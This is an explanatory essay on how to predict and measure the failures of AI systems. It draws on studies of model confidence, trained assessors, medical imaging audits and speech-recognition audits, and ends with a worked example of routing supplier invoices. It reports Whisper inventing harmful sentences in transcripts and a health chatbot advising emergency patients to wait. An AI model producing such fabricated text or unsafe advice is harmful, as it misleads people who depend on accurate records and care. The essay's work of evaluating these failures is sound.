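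Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58 to 17 percent, and it fell slightly more in the runs that eventually succeeded.

A system that is 90 percent accurate cannot be overconfident by more than ten points on average, so the gaps in the table would shrink on easier work. Discrimination could stay weak, however. In the Princeton study, newer models were better calibrated, but their discrimination improved on only one of the two benchmarks.

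#### Learning when to decline

A model with some ability to rank tasks by how likely it is to succeed may still fail to use that ability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) examined this, first by asking models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, although Claude models did improve from one version to the next.

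Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine tasks in a row, paying a dollar for each success and deducting a dollar for each failure. They chose the tasks so that the model would succeed on about half. After failing some tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half of the offers, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet's ranking of the tasks had not improved, so it must have made better use of the ranking it already had. With an AUROC of 0.5, declining more offers would not have raised its expected profit, because it would still have failed half of the tasks it accepted.

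On longer repairs, the Claude Sonnet models in this study became more overconfident as they worked, whereas the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 in the other experiment fell. This may be because the Sonnet models rated their own work in progress, while a separate agent judged Opus's.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that pooling results over many steps and tasks mixes real foresight with the effects of task difficulty and how far the agent has progressed. For example, if long runs fail more often, an agent that lowered its confidence a little at every step would appear to foresee failure even if it never examined its work.

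### Predictors trained on past results

The second approach is to train a separate program, called an assessor, on a record of which inputs the system got right. An assessor can predict errors from the input alone, so the firm can reroute an invoice before the system reads it.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, propose testing a model and its assessor as a pair. The user sets an error tolerance, such as 5 percent. The test ranks the cases by the assessor's predicted chance of success and accepts as many as possible from the top while keeping the error rate among them within the tolerance. The result is the share of cases accepted, called the coverage at that tolerance.

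A less accurate system can do better on this measure. In an example from the paper, one system is 66 percent accurate, and its assessor's predictions have a Brier score of 0.132. The other system is 50 percent accurate, but its assessor's score is 0.029. The second system and its assessor handle more cases at low error tolerances because the system's failures are easier to predict.

The same happens with the invoices if the firm tolerates an error rate of up to 5 percent. It cannot use System A at all, because any set of invoices it accepts has an expected error rate of 10 percent. With System C, it can accept all the clean printouts and some of the poor scans, which together make up 88 percent of the invoices. Even if the share of poor scans doubled and System C's accuracy fell to 81 percent, the firm could still accept 66 percent of the invoices.

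#### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Real assessors have not come close to this. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 models with 12 simple assessors, which they trained on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The assessors saw only a numerical summary of each question's text. On new questions from the same benchmark, most performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. Coverage was good at a tolerance of 20 percent, dropped sharply at 10 percent, and was close to zero for every pair below 5 percent. Results were worse on a different benchmark, where the pairs that had led on MMLU-Pro were no longer the best.

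These assessors were meant as a starting point for others to improve on. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a more elaborate method called ADeLe. The paper has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's project page, *ADeLe*. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of social sciences, and also rated how hard the answer was to guess. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. For each of 15 models, an assessor then learned which combinations of demands led to failure.

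The researchers tested it on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They compared it with an assessor that used a numerical summary of the text and with a small language model trained to predict success from the full text. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward more accurate models.

| Assessor's input | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
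| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Summary of the text | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Full text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

All three seem to work well on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar benchmarks the summary of the text predicted no better than chance. For o1, the most accurate model in the study at 84 percent, the demand ratings' predictive score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers attribute much of the fall to training data with too few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models.

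The summary of the text did much better here on familiar tasks than a similar approach did in *PredictaBoard*. One likely reason is that the 20 benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so an assessor can do well by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. This doesn't help with a benchmark it has never seen, and it helps less in *PredictaBoard*, which trained and tested its assessors within a single benchmark. A firm that buys an assessor should therefore ask for its AUROC within each kind of invoice as well as overall.

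Trained assessors can predict a model's failures better than the model's own confidence does. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work that found this on more than 100 language tasks. But an assessor needs a new record of right and wrong answers for each new model, unless it is built to share information between models.

#### Predictions from unusual wording

An assessor can also use the model's reaction to the input. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, measured how probable a model finds each word of a sentence before it answers a question about it. The surprisal of a word is

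surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Their idea is that a model which finds a sentence surprising has probably misunderstood it. They tested this with seven open models, which had to decide whether phrases were literal or figurative. Their assessors used surprisal and three related measures, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

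The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors the assessor catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, simple averages of word probabilities detected none of the errors on idioms, for an F1 of 0. The best assessor with the new measures for the whole sentence reached 6 percent, and adding measures for the idiom itself raised this to 28 percent. An assessor with a score of 28 percent still misses most errors or gives many false alarms.

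Much higher F1 scores for small models are weak evidence that their failures can be predicted, because an assessor can score well on a model that is usually wrong by flagging every case. All the simple averages had an F1 of 98.9 percent for Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset, but flagging every case would give the same score if the model were wrong about 98 percent of the time. For a system that is 90 percent accurate, flagging every case gives an F1 of only 18 percent, so F1 scores for systems with different accuracies are not comparable.

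#### Newer work

Two studies from 2026 suggest that prediction remains hard on unfamiliar work. One of them, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, estimates how hard a task will be for an agent without running it. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.225 with actual difficulty, so they accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in difficulty.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) examines which tasks a model does worse on when it receives several at once. A given model did worse on the same tasks repeatedly, and a simple assessor could partly predict from a task's description whether it would be one of them. The paper reports that the effects found in open models also occur in Claude Opus 5, which is 89.5 percent accurate when given the tasks one at a time. A firm that sends invoices to a model in batches might use such an assessor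 to decide which ones to send alone.

### People as predictors

People who use a system every day also form expectations about when it will fail. Early studies of language models found these expectations unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that people who took a 2024 quiz by the researcher Nicholas Carlini did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly.

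Two other studies from 2024 suggest why. Vafa and co-authors found that people who had seen some of a model's answers expected too much of its later ones, especially with larger models and where mistakes had serious consequences. Zhou and co-authors, writing in *Nature*, found that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. A model that solves a hard problem may still fail an easy one in the same subject, which few people would expect of a human expert.

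In earlier research, Bansal and co-authors suggested in 2019 that a system's errors are easy to learn when they follow a simple rule and occur consistently. System B's errors meet both conditions if a clerk recognises that the invoices are handwritten. System C's errors follow an equally simple rule but occur inconsistently. A clerk who checks three poor scans has a 16 percent chance of finding all three correct, and may then conclude that the system handles poor scans well.

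Recent work is more hopeful, at least where there is a rule that people can find. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) had participants predict the behaviour of several algorithms. Those who had worked out an algorithm's actual objective were right 97.5 percent of the time, and those who came close were right 90 percent. When the objective met the study's conditions, which included being compact, 61 percent of participants found it or came close. Otherwise, fewer than 1 percent did.

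The algorithms in this experiment had a definite objective, while a language model's errors may not follow one. Still, the result fits the students' wrong guesses in the photograph experiment and Stringham and colleagues' finding that people can learn a language model's error patterns. However, people can also predict well with the wrong rule. Eight percent of the participants were right at least 80 percent of the time using a rule that had little or nothing to do with the real one, and such a rule may fail when the cases change.

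A clerk's sense of which cases are difficult can also be misleading. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple predictors on a model's internal activity, recorded before it produced any output. They could predict whether the model would succeed, but what was difficult for the model differed systematically from what people judged to be difficult. The system may therefore easily process an invoice that a clerk has to read twice and fail on one that looks simple.

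The share of correct predictions is a poor test of any of these methods, because someone who always expects the system to be right will be correct about 90 percent of the time. A fairer test is to take the same 200 invoices and compare the 40 that the clerk rates riskiest, the 40 that the assessor rates riskiest and the 40 on which the system reports the least confidence. The system will misread about 20 of the 200, and a random 40 would include about four of those. If the clerk's 40 include twelve, the clerk knows something about the system's weaknesses. The firm should then repeat the comparison on invoices from new suppliers, since that is where the trained assessors in these studies lost most of their advantage.

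## Observations of systems in use

Once the firm is using the system, it no longer has to guess how often poor scans or odd layouts will turn up, because its records contain the real mix of invoices, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Its accounts also show what some of the errors cost. But the records seldom contain the correct amounts, because the firm bought the system so that nobody would have to read every invoice.

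The firm therefore learns mainly about errors that somebody notices. Suppose System A reads 50 invoices too low and 50 too high in a month. If suppliers report 90 percent of the underpayments and 10 percent of the overpayments, the firm hears of 50 errors, 45 of them underpayments. It would wrongly conclude that the system is 95 percent accurate and that it tends to read amounts too low.

Public reports of failures have a similar gap. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, mention Air Canada's chatbot, whose wrong information about bereavement fares led to a legal case. The case shows how serious such an error can be, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of customers who asked about these fares. Because incident reports rarely include such numbers, Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes of failure, not to estimate rates.

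Auditors can measure a real system's error rates by collecting cases, establishing the correct answers and running the system on them. Because the auditors choose the mix of cases, even a careful audit of a widely used product does not show how often its users encounter errors.

### X-rays without a chest drain

The classic medical example predates current systems. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested image models on stored X-rays, so no patient's treatment depended on the results. One model found 98.1 percent of 643 hip fractures. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. The model had found only 91.1 percent of cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0 percent of fractures that were hard to see. Cervical fractures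 made up 13 percent of all the fractures but about seven of the twelve the model missed.

A more serious error was a chest X-ray model's tendency to miss collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. The model was trained on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, and its overall AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87. A radiologist found the problem by reviewing the model's mistakes, and the team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

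Because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, the overall figure mostly measured performance on treated patients. The model performed worse on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal, than on treated ones, which are usually harmless.

On a third set of X-rays, which showed bones and joints, the model did worst on degenerative joint disease. Faulty labels may be part of the reason, because the original labels marked only 60 percent of the images showing this disease as abnormal.

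Later studies still find groups of cases on which models do worse. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that failures in medical imaging are often concentrated in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, and warns that developers may lack the records needed to sort cases into those groups. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models reading mammograms were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly linked to missed abnormalities, so an audit limited to those two categories would have found no weak group.

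### Invented sentences in transcripts

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, became known for adding sentences that nobody had spoken. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings came from research interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and with a control group. Whisper invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent, in at least one run. About 38 percent of the affected transcripts contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness.

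The invented text usually changed from run to run. When one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl the first time and one about egg wash the second. Koenecke and colleagues therefore looked for inventions in recordings whose two transcripts differed.

But mostly the same recordings were affected in both runs. The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, so 125 recordings failed twice and 62 failed once. If every recording had had the same chance of failing, only about two would have failed twice. The counts imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.8. The true value may be higher, because the search overlooked recordings that had the same invented text both times.

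#### Pauses and aphasia

Whisper invented text for 1.7 percent of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of the control recordings. Speakers with aphasia supplied 41 percent of all recordings and 49 percent of those with invented text, so a firm that checked only their transcripts would have missed about half of the affected recordings.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that Whisper turns background noise during pauses into words. Stretches without speech took up 41 percent of recording time for speakers with aphasia and 15 percent for the control group. A statistical model linked failures to longer pauses and more words. Once both were accounted for, aphasia itself had no clearly significant effect. But pauses do little to predict which recordings fail. Among speakers with aphasia, the recordings that failed were on average 42.4 percent without speech, and the others 40.6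 percent. Why the same 125 recordings failed twice remains mostly unexplained.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports a sharper contrast in longer recordings from the same archive. The team confirmed at least 56 cases of invented text among 6,185 Whisper transcripts from October 2023. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 53, although they supplied only 70 percent of the recordings. The team also made small edits to some recordings, such as adding seconds of silence. Whisper then produced invented text 85 times for speakers with aphasia and 65 times for the control group, which suggests that silence can cause the error whoever is speaking.

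Mei and colleagues found no invented text from five services that compete with Whisper, but all six systems made ordinary transcription errors more often on speech from people with aphasia. The best choice of system also depended on the speaker. Whisper had the third-lowest word error rate for the mildest form of aphasia and the highest for the most severe form, although only 12 participants had the most severe form.

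#### After the 2023 tests

In December 2023, after an update to Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings and found invented text in only 12. Some recordings would have had none on a third run by chance, even without the update. But in 80 percent of cases, a recording that produced invented text in one of the first two runs also did so in the other, so chance explains only a small part of the improvement. Nine of the 12 recordings came from speakers with aphasia, which is too few to show that the update helped those speakers less.

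*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that invented no harmful text on the recordings identified by the first audit, but repeated itself in loops on ten of them. Later versions of Whisper still had trouble with audio that contained no speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that Whisper large-v3 invented text for 86.88 percent of such clips. Adjusting the model's internal activity cut this to 27.33 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), developers have trained other speech systems on Whisper's transcripts, and those systems can inherit the fault.

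These tests don't give an error rate for ordinary recordings, most of which contain speech. Mei and colleagues cite a press report that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits. That figure gives the amount of use but not the number of errors, the reverse of the Air Canada case.

### Emergencies in a health chatbot

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises consumers on medical questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether it told people to seek care urgently enough (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 patient stories, each with and without test results and examination findings. They varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. Three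 doctors had decided beforehand how urgent each case was.

The table covers the 15 stories with a single correct answer, on which the chatbot was 66 percent accurate.

| Correct advice | Stories | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to an emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% |

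The most worrying errors, 33 responses that told emergency patients to see a doctor within a day or two, came from only two stories. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists 28 failures in 32 responses for a severe asthma attack and 5 in 32 for a dangerous complication of diabetes. In an additional test of four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no errors in 128 responses. Averaged over all six emergencies, the failure rate would be 17 percent instead of 52.

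Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how a condition is developing. The asthma responses fit this explanation, since they often mentioned a warning sign and then dismissed it. But two stories are too few to show a general weakness, however many versions of each the team tested.

Small differences in the input could change the result completely. In a story about a patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results, and in none when it included normal results. For patients who could safely stay at home, accuracy was 65.6 percent with test results and 4.7 percent without. People who write to a chatbot from home rarely have test results, so the lower figure may be closer to what they experience. The test also required a one-letter recommendation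 and did not let the chatbot ask questions, which could make it look worse than it is in conversation.

Other studies of medical advice found different patterns. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were 89 percent accurate overall. They usually recognised emergencies, but more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be managed at home. Half of the cases were emergencies, so a test with more minor complaints would probably have given a lower average. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested the newer ChatGPT-5.5 on questions about breathing problems. The model's advice was acceptable in 84 percent of 50 high-risk responses and 91 percent of the other 100. Neither study tested ChatGPT Health, so neither shows whether OpenAI has corrected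 the asthma error.

### Updates that move the errors

An update can raise a system's accuracy and still harm the firm that uses it. Suppose the firm sends System C's poor scans to a clerk who is always right, and the supplier then releases a new version of the system.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 800 clean printouts | 99% | 96% |
| Accuracy on 200 poor scans | 54% | 78% |
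| Overall accuracy | 90% | 92.4% |
| Errors left after the clerk's work | 8 | 32 |

The new version makes fewer errors, but more of them are on invoices that nobody checks. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about a system's reliability stops being valid when its model, documents or tools change. The firm would need to measure accuracy on clean printouts again, because the overall figure would show only the improvement.

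An update to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had mixed effects. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested the summaries for the New York Times in late 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and again in early 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy over 4,326 searches rose from 85 to 91 percent, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the linked sources also rose, from 37 to 56 percent.

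By these figures, the share of answers that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54 to 40 percent. The update helped people who only wanted the right answer but hurt those who had to check it against its source.

Google objected that the test questions, from a public benchmark, do not resemble real searches and that some of the expected answers are wrong. Both problems would affect the two tests equally, so they cast more doubt on the 91 percent figure than on the change between tests. The fall in verifiable answers is also open to question because language models did the marking, with only a small check by people, and Oumi could not see all the text that Google had supplied to Gemini. Some answers may therefore have had support that the test missed.

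### Which audits become known

The audits largely agree with the laboratory experiments. Invented text kept appearing in transcripts of the same recordings, just as programming agents kept failing the same tasks. Adding test results to a message could reverse an outcome, as irrelevant sentences did in maths problems. The audits also show that some identifiable groups may explain far more of the errors than others. A chest drain made a large difference to the X-ray model's performance, while aphasia explained little of the repeated errors in Whisper's first test.

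But these audits cannot be used to estimate how common strong clusters are, because audits that find one are more likely to be published and remembered. Suppose researchers audit 100 products and find a strong cluster in 20. If they publish 80 percent of the audits that found one and 20 percent of the others, readers will see 16 of each, so half of the published audits will describe a strong cluster even though only a fifth of the products had one. These rates are invented, but even a modest preference for publishing striking results would make strong clusters look more common than they are.

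Companies have the opposite incentive when they test their own products. Mei and colleagues mention the risk that industry audits select favourable results, and many of those audits report only a single average error rate. Combining published audits from both sides would not remove either bias. To get a fairer estimate, auditors would need to choose the products and groups in advance and publish every result.

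## A worked decision: testing and deploying a 90 percent-accurate system

The firm now has to decide whether System C may read supplier invoices without a clerk checking the amounts. The example follows that decision from the first requirement to the audits after launch. The firm's costs, test results and error rates are all invented.

### What the firm can tolerate

The firm receives 1,000 invoices a month. Checking one costs $4 in a clerk's time and leaves 99.8 percent of amounts correct. An unnoticed wrong amount costs an average of $200 in overpayments, late fees and letters to suppliers.

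The managers decide that at most 2 percent of the invoices paid without a check may have a wrong amount, and that the test must support this with 95 percent confidence. They will choose the cheapest arrangement that meets this limit.

A limit on overall accuracy would not protect the firm, because good results on easy invoices can make up for bad ones elsewhere. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that with any weighted average of scores, one system can rank above another and still do worse on a critical item. It therefore recommends a separate limit for each critical item, such as the amount, the currency and the supplier's identity. This example follows only the amount, but the firm would also need a limit for the bank account number.

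### A first round to find weak slices

A test can look for faults or estimate how often a system will fail in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that a test designed to find faults is not automatically suited to estimating how often the system will fail. In a classic study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

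The firm therefore tests in two rounds, using different invoices in each. For the first, it takes 400 invoices from the past quarter whose amounts clerks have already confirmed. It picks 250 at random and adds 50 of each of three rare or costly kinds: invoices in euros, invoices above $20,000, and credit notes, where a missed minus sign turns a refund into a payment. System C reads each invoice five times.

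Most of the errors are on poor scans, and System C reads most of those scans correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. It also seems weak on euro invoices, misreading 9 of 50 on the first run. But it misreads only 10 of 100 fresh euro invoices, which is no worse than its average. The firm dismisses the euro result as a false discovery but still treats poor scans as a weak spot, because their error rate is high on fresh cases too.

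The first round may have missed some kinds of error. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for unseen species, gives a rough idea of the risk. If two kinds of error each appeared on exactly one of the 250 random invoices, the chance that the next invoice has a new kind of error is about 2/250, or 0.8 percent.

The usual margin of error for this estimate assumes the tester fixed the sample size beforehand. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound that stays valid even if the tester looks at the results after every case and stops once the bound is low enough. This bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated looks on records of real sessions with programming agents. The paper also extends the method to tests whose mix of cases differs from real use, which the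 firm would need for its extra euro invoices and credit notes.

### How many cases the second round needs

If the true error rate is e, the chance that n independent cases contain no error is (1 − e)^n. A test without errors supports an error rate below e at 95 percent confidence if this chance is 5 percent or less, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

| Accuracy to support | Independent cases, with no errors |
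|---|---|
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 |

Each additional nine of reliability multiplies the number of test cases needed by about ten. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing alone would need about three billion runs without a failure to support an error rate of one in a billion. If the firm wanted 95 percent confidence in three items jointly, it could test each at 98.3 percent confidence, which raises the number of cases for each item from 299 to 408.

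A test that allows some errors needs more cases. Showing with 90 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 5 percent takes 45 cases with no errors, 77 with one, 105 with two or 306 with ten, according to *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for testing systems that learn by trial and error.

For the firm's 2 percent limit, reading 149 clean printouts without an error would be enough. But at 99 percent accuracy, System C has only a 22 percent chance of doing that. The firm decides to test 200 poor scans and 600 clean printouts, with up to six errors allowed on the printouts. It fixes these numbers in advance because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the 95 percent figure wrong.

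System C misreads six of the 600 printouts, or 1 percent. The upper limit for the true error rate, u, is the rate at which six or fewer errors would occur only 5 percent of the time:

sum over k from 0 to 6 of C(600, k) × u^k × (1 − u)^(600 − k) = 0.05

where C(600, k) is the number of ways to choose k invoices out of 600. The solution, which statisticians call the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, is 1.96 percent. The printouts pass, but a seventh error would have raised the limit to 2.2 percent and failed them.

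The firm was somewhat lucky, because a slice with exactly 99 percent accuracy passes this test only about 61 percent of the time. A larger test would make the firm less likely to reject a slice that is good enough. With 1,500 printouts, it could allow 20 errors, and a slice with 99 percent accuracy would pass about 92 percent of the time.

### Why reruns do not count as new cases

The firm could save work by having the system read 59 invoices five times each instead of 295 different invoices once, but the test would be weaker. All 295 readings could be right, and seem to support nearly 99 percent accuracy, even if the system always fails on 3 percent of invoices. The chance that 59 randomly chosen invoices include none of these is 17 percent, however often the system reads each one. With 295 different invoices, the chance would be about 1 in 8,000.

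The second round uses each invoice once, because reruns show whether errors repeat but not how the system performs on invoices outside the sample. A rerun would provide as much information as a new invoice only if the intraclass correlation were 0, as with System A.

Published results can blur this distinction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines a safety test in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early model. The model gave a response that counted as harmful on four of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent at 95 percent confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which they would need to estimate how often a response sent to a user would be harmful.

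Errors on different invoices can also be correlated. Suppose the 600 printouts came from 60 suppliers with ten invoices each, and errors on one supplier's invoices had a correlation of 0.1. With the same discount used for correlated votes, the 600 would give about as much information as 316 invoices from different suppliers. Kaur cautions that this adjusted number is only an approximation and should not be used in the exact formula above. The simplest precaution is to take no more than one or two invoices from each supplier.

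### From the test mix to the real mix

The firm tested more poor scans than it would have found in a random sample of 800 invoices.

| | Tested | Wrong | Accuracy | Share of real invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean printouts | 600 | 6 | 99% | 80% |
| Poor scans | 200 | 92 | 54% | 20% |

The plain average over the test is 702/800, or 87.8 percent. Weighting each slice by its real share gives

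0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 90%

The weights can matter more than the choice of system. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. A user who asks four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see 84 percent accuracy. If the proportions were reversed, accuracy would be 62 percent.

For the poor scans, the 95 percent interval for accuracy runs from about 47 to 61 percent. This is wide, but the firm does not need to narrow it if it would make the same decision at either end.

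### The routing rule

Let p be the accuracy of a slice, L the loss from an unnoticed error, c the cost of a review, and r the accuracy after review. Paying an invoice unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Sending it to a clerk first has an expected cost of c + (1 − r) × L. The firm should automate a slice, which here means paying without a check, when the first cost is lower. That condition simplifies to

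(r − p) × L < c

The left side is the value of a review, meaning the loss it prevents on average.

| Slice | Value of a review | Cost of a review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean printouts | (0.998 − 0.99) × $200 = $1.60 | $4 | Automate |
| Poor scans | (0.998 − 0.54) × $200 = $91.60 | $4 | Review |

Lonkar derives the same rule, which becomes Chow's rule if the clerk is always right. With these costs, the rule is to automate any slice that is more than 97.8 percent accurate. The clean printouts qualify even at the pessimistic end of their interval, where a review would be worth $3.52. The poor scans are far below the threshold across their whole interval.

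The monthly costs of the possible arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Unnoticed errors | Reviews and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | 0 | 100 | $20,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 2 | $4,400 |
| Review only poor scans | 200 | 8.4 | $2,480 |

The repeated runs from the first round may allow a further saving. If errors on clean printouts are one-off slips, as they are in System C, the firm can have the system read each printout twice and send a clerk only those where the two readings give different amounts. The clerk would review about 16 printouts a month, at a cost of $63, and unnoticed errors on printouts would fall from eight to about 0.1.

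### When the decision changes

The calculation assumes that the firm recognises every poor scan, that clerks stay attentive and that errors cost about $200. Each assumption can fail.

#### Poor scans that look clean

Suppose the software that sorts invoices by image quality lets 40 of the 200 poor scans through. The unchecked pile then holds 840 invoices with about 26 errors, an error rate of 3.1 percent. Reviewing an invoice from this pile is worth $5.89, so checking everything is cheaper than trusting the sorting. The pile exceeds the firm's 2 percent limit once 19 poor scans slip through, and checking everything becomes cheaper once 22 do.

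The firm should therefore have the sorting software, rather than a careful person, pick the 600 "clean printouts" for the test, so that the sample includes the scans the software would wrongly sort as clean in use. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors, as they do for a mixed pile labeled 99 percent.

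Real routing systems can find a hard group of tasks without making the rest safe. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes one that sorted 1,405 labelling tasks from online retail. It sent 21.7 percent of them to people. On those tasks, the standard model was only 39.7 percent accurate, and a model that reasoned for longer was 33.8 percent accurate. The standard model was still only 75 to 77 percent accurate on the remaining tasks, which would be far outside this firm's limit.

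#### Tired reviewers

Clerk fatigue hardly affects the decision about poor scans. Even if clerks read only 80 percent of them correctly, a review is worth (0.8 − 0.54) × $200 = $52. Fatigue matters more for the clean printouts, because a clerk who looks at hundreds of correct amounts may start to approve amounts without reading them, or change some that were right. If accuracy after review fell below 99 percent, reviewing the printouts would add errors as well as costs.

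The rule is most sensitive to the clerks' accuracy for slices in between. Suppose the firm starts to accept phone photographs, which System C reads with 95 percent accuracy. A review is worth $9.60 if clerks reach 99.8 percent accuracy but only $3 if they reach 96.5 percent. In the second case, the rule favours automation, but a 5 percent error rate exceeds the firm's limit. The firm should improve the reviews instead, perhaps by giving each clerk fewer invoices.

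The firm has to measure r. Lonkar suggests recording how often reviewers fix the system's errors, accept them, change amounts that were right, or pass a case on. The firm can mix invoices with known amounts into the clerks' work and count how often each of these happens.

If the clerks have time for only 150 reviews, the firm should choose the invoices with the largest expected saving after the cost of review, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows. These are not always the invoices most likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should depend on whether a reviewer can correct the error. A clerk cannot correct errors from an unreadable scan, so the firm should ask the supplier for a new copy.

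#### Rare errors that cost far more

Suppose ten of the 800 clean printouts each month are for large sums, and an error on one costs $5,000. If System C is 99 percent accurate on these too, each review is worth $40, and the firm should check all ten, at a total cost of $40 a month. System C would need to be more than 99.72 percent accurate before the firm could automate them. Supporting that figure would take 1,069 large invoices without an error, and the firm would need almost nine years to receive that many.

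Severe errors on ordinary invoices are harder to handle because nobody can identify those invoices beforehand. System C might occasionally read $1,250.00 as $12,500.00. If such an error costs $10,000 and other errors still cost $200, the average loss per error reaches $500 when about 3 percent of errors are severe. At that percentage, reviewing a clean printout is worth the $4 it costs, and at any higher percentage the firm should review everything.

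The acceptance test provides almost no information about the share of errors that are severe. It found six errors on clean printouts, and even if none was severe, the true share could be as high as 39 percent at 95 percent confidence. Pan and colleagues note that such uneven losses are common with AI agents, where most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic.

A separate safeguard is more practical than a larger test. The firm can compare each amount with the purchase order, or check that the subtotal and tax add up to the total, and send any mismatch to a clerk. Lonkar points out that when the figures don't add up, the mistake may be the supplier's, which the firm would also want to know.

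### Audits and retesting

Each month after launch, a clerk reads 50 invoices chosen at random from those the firm paid unchecked, without seeing the system's amounts. Each monthly audit costs $200. Complaints cannot replace the audit, because suppliers report underpayments far more often than overpayments.

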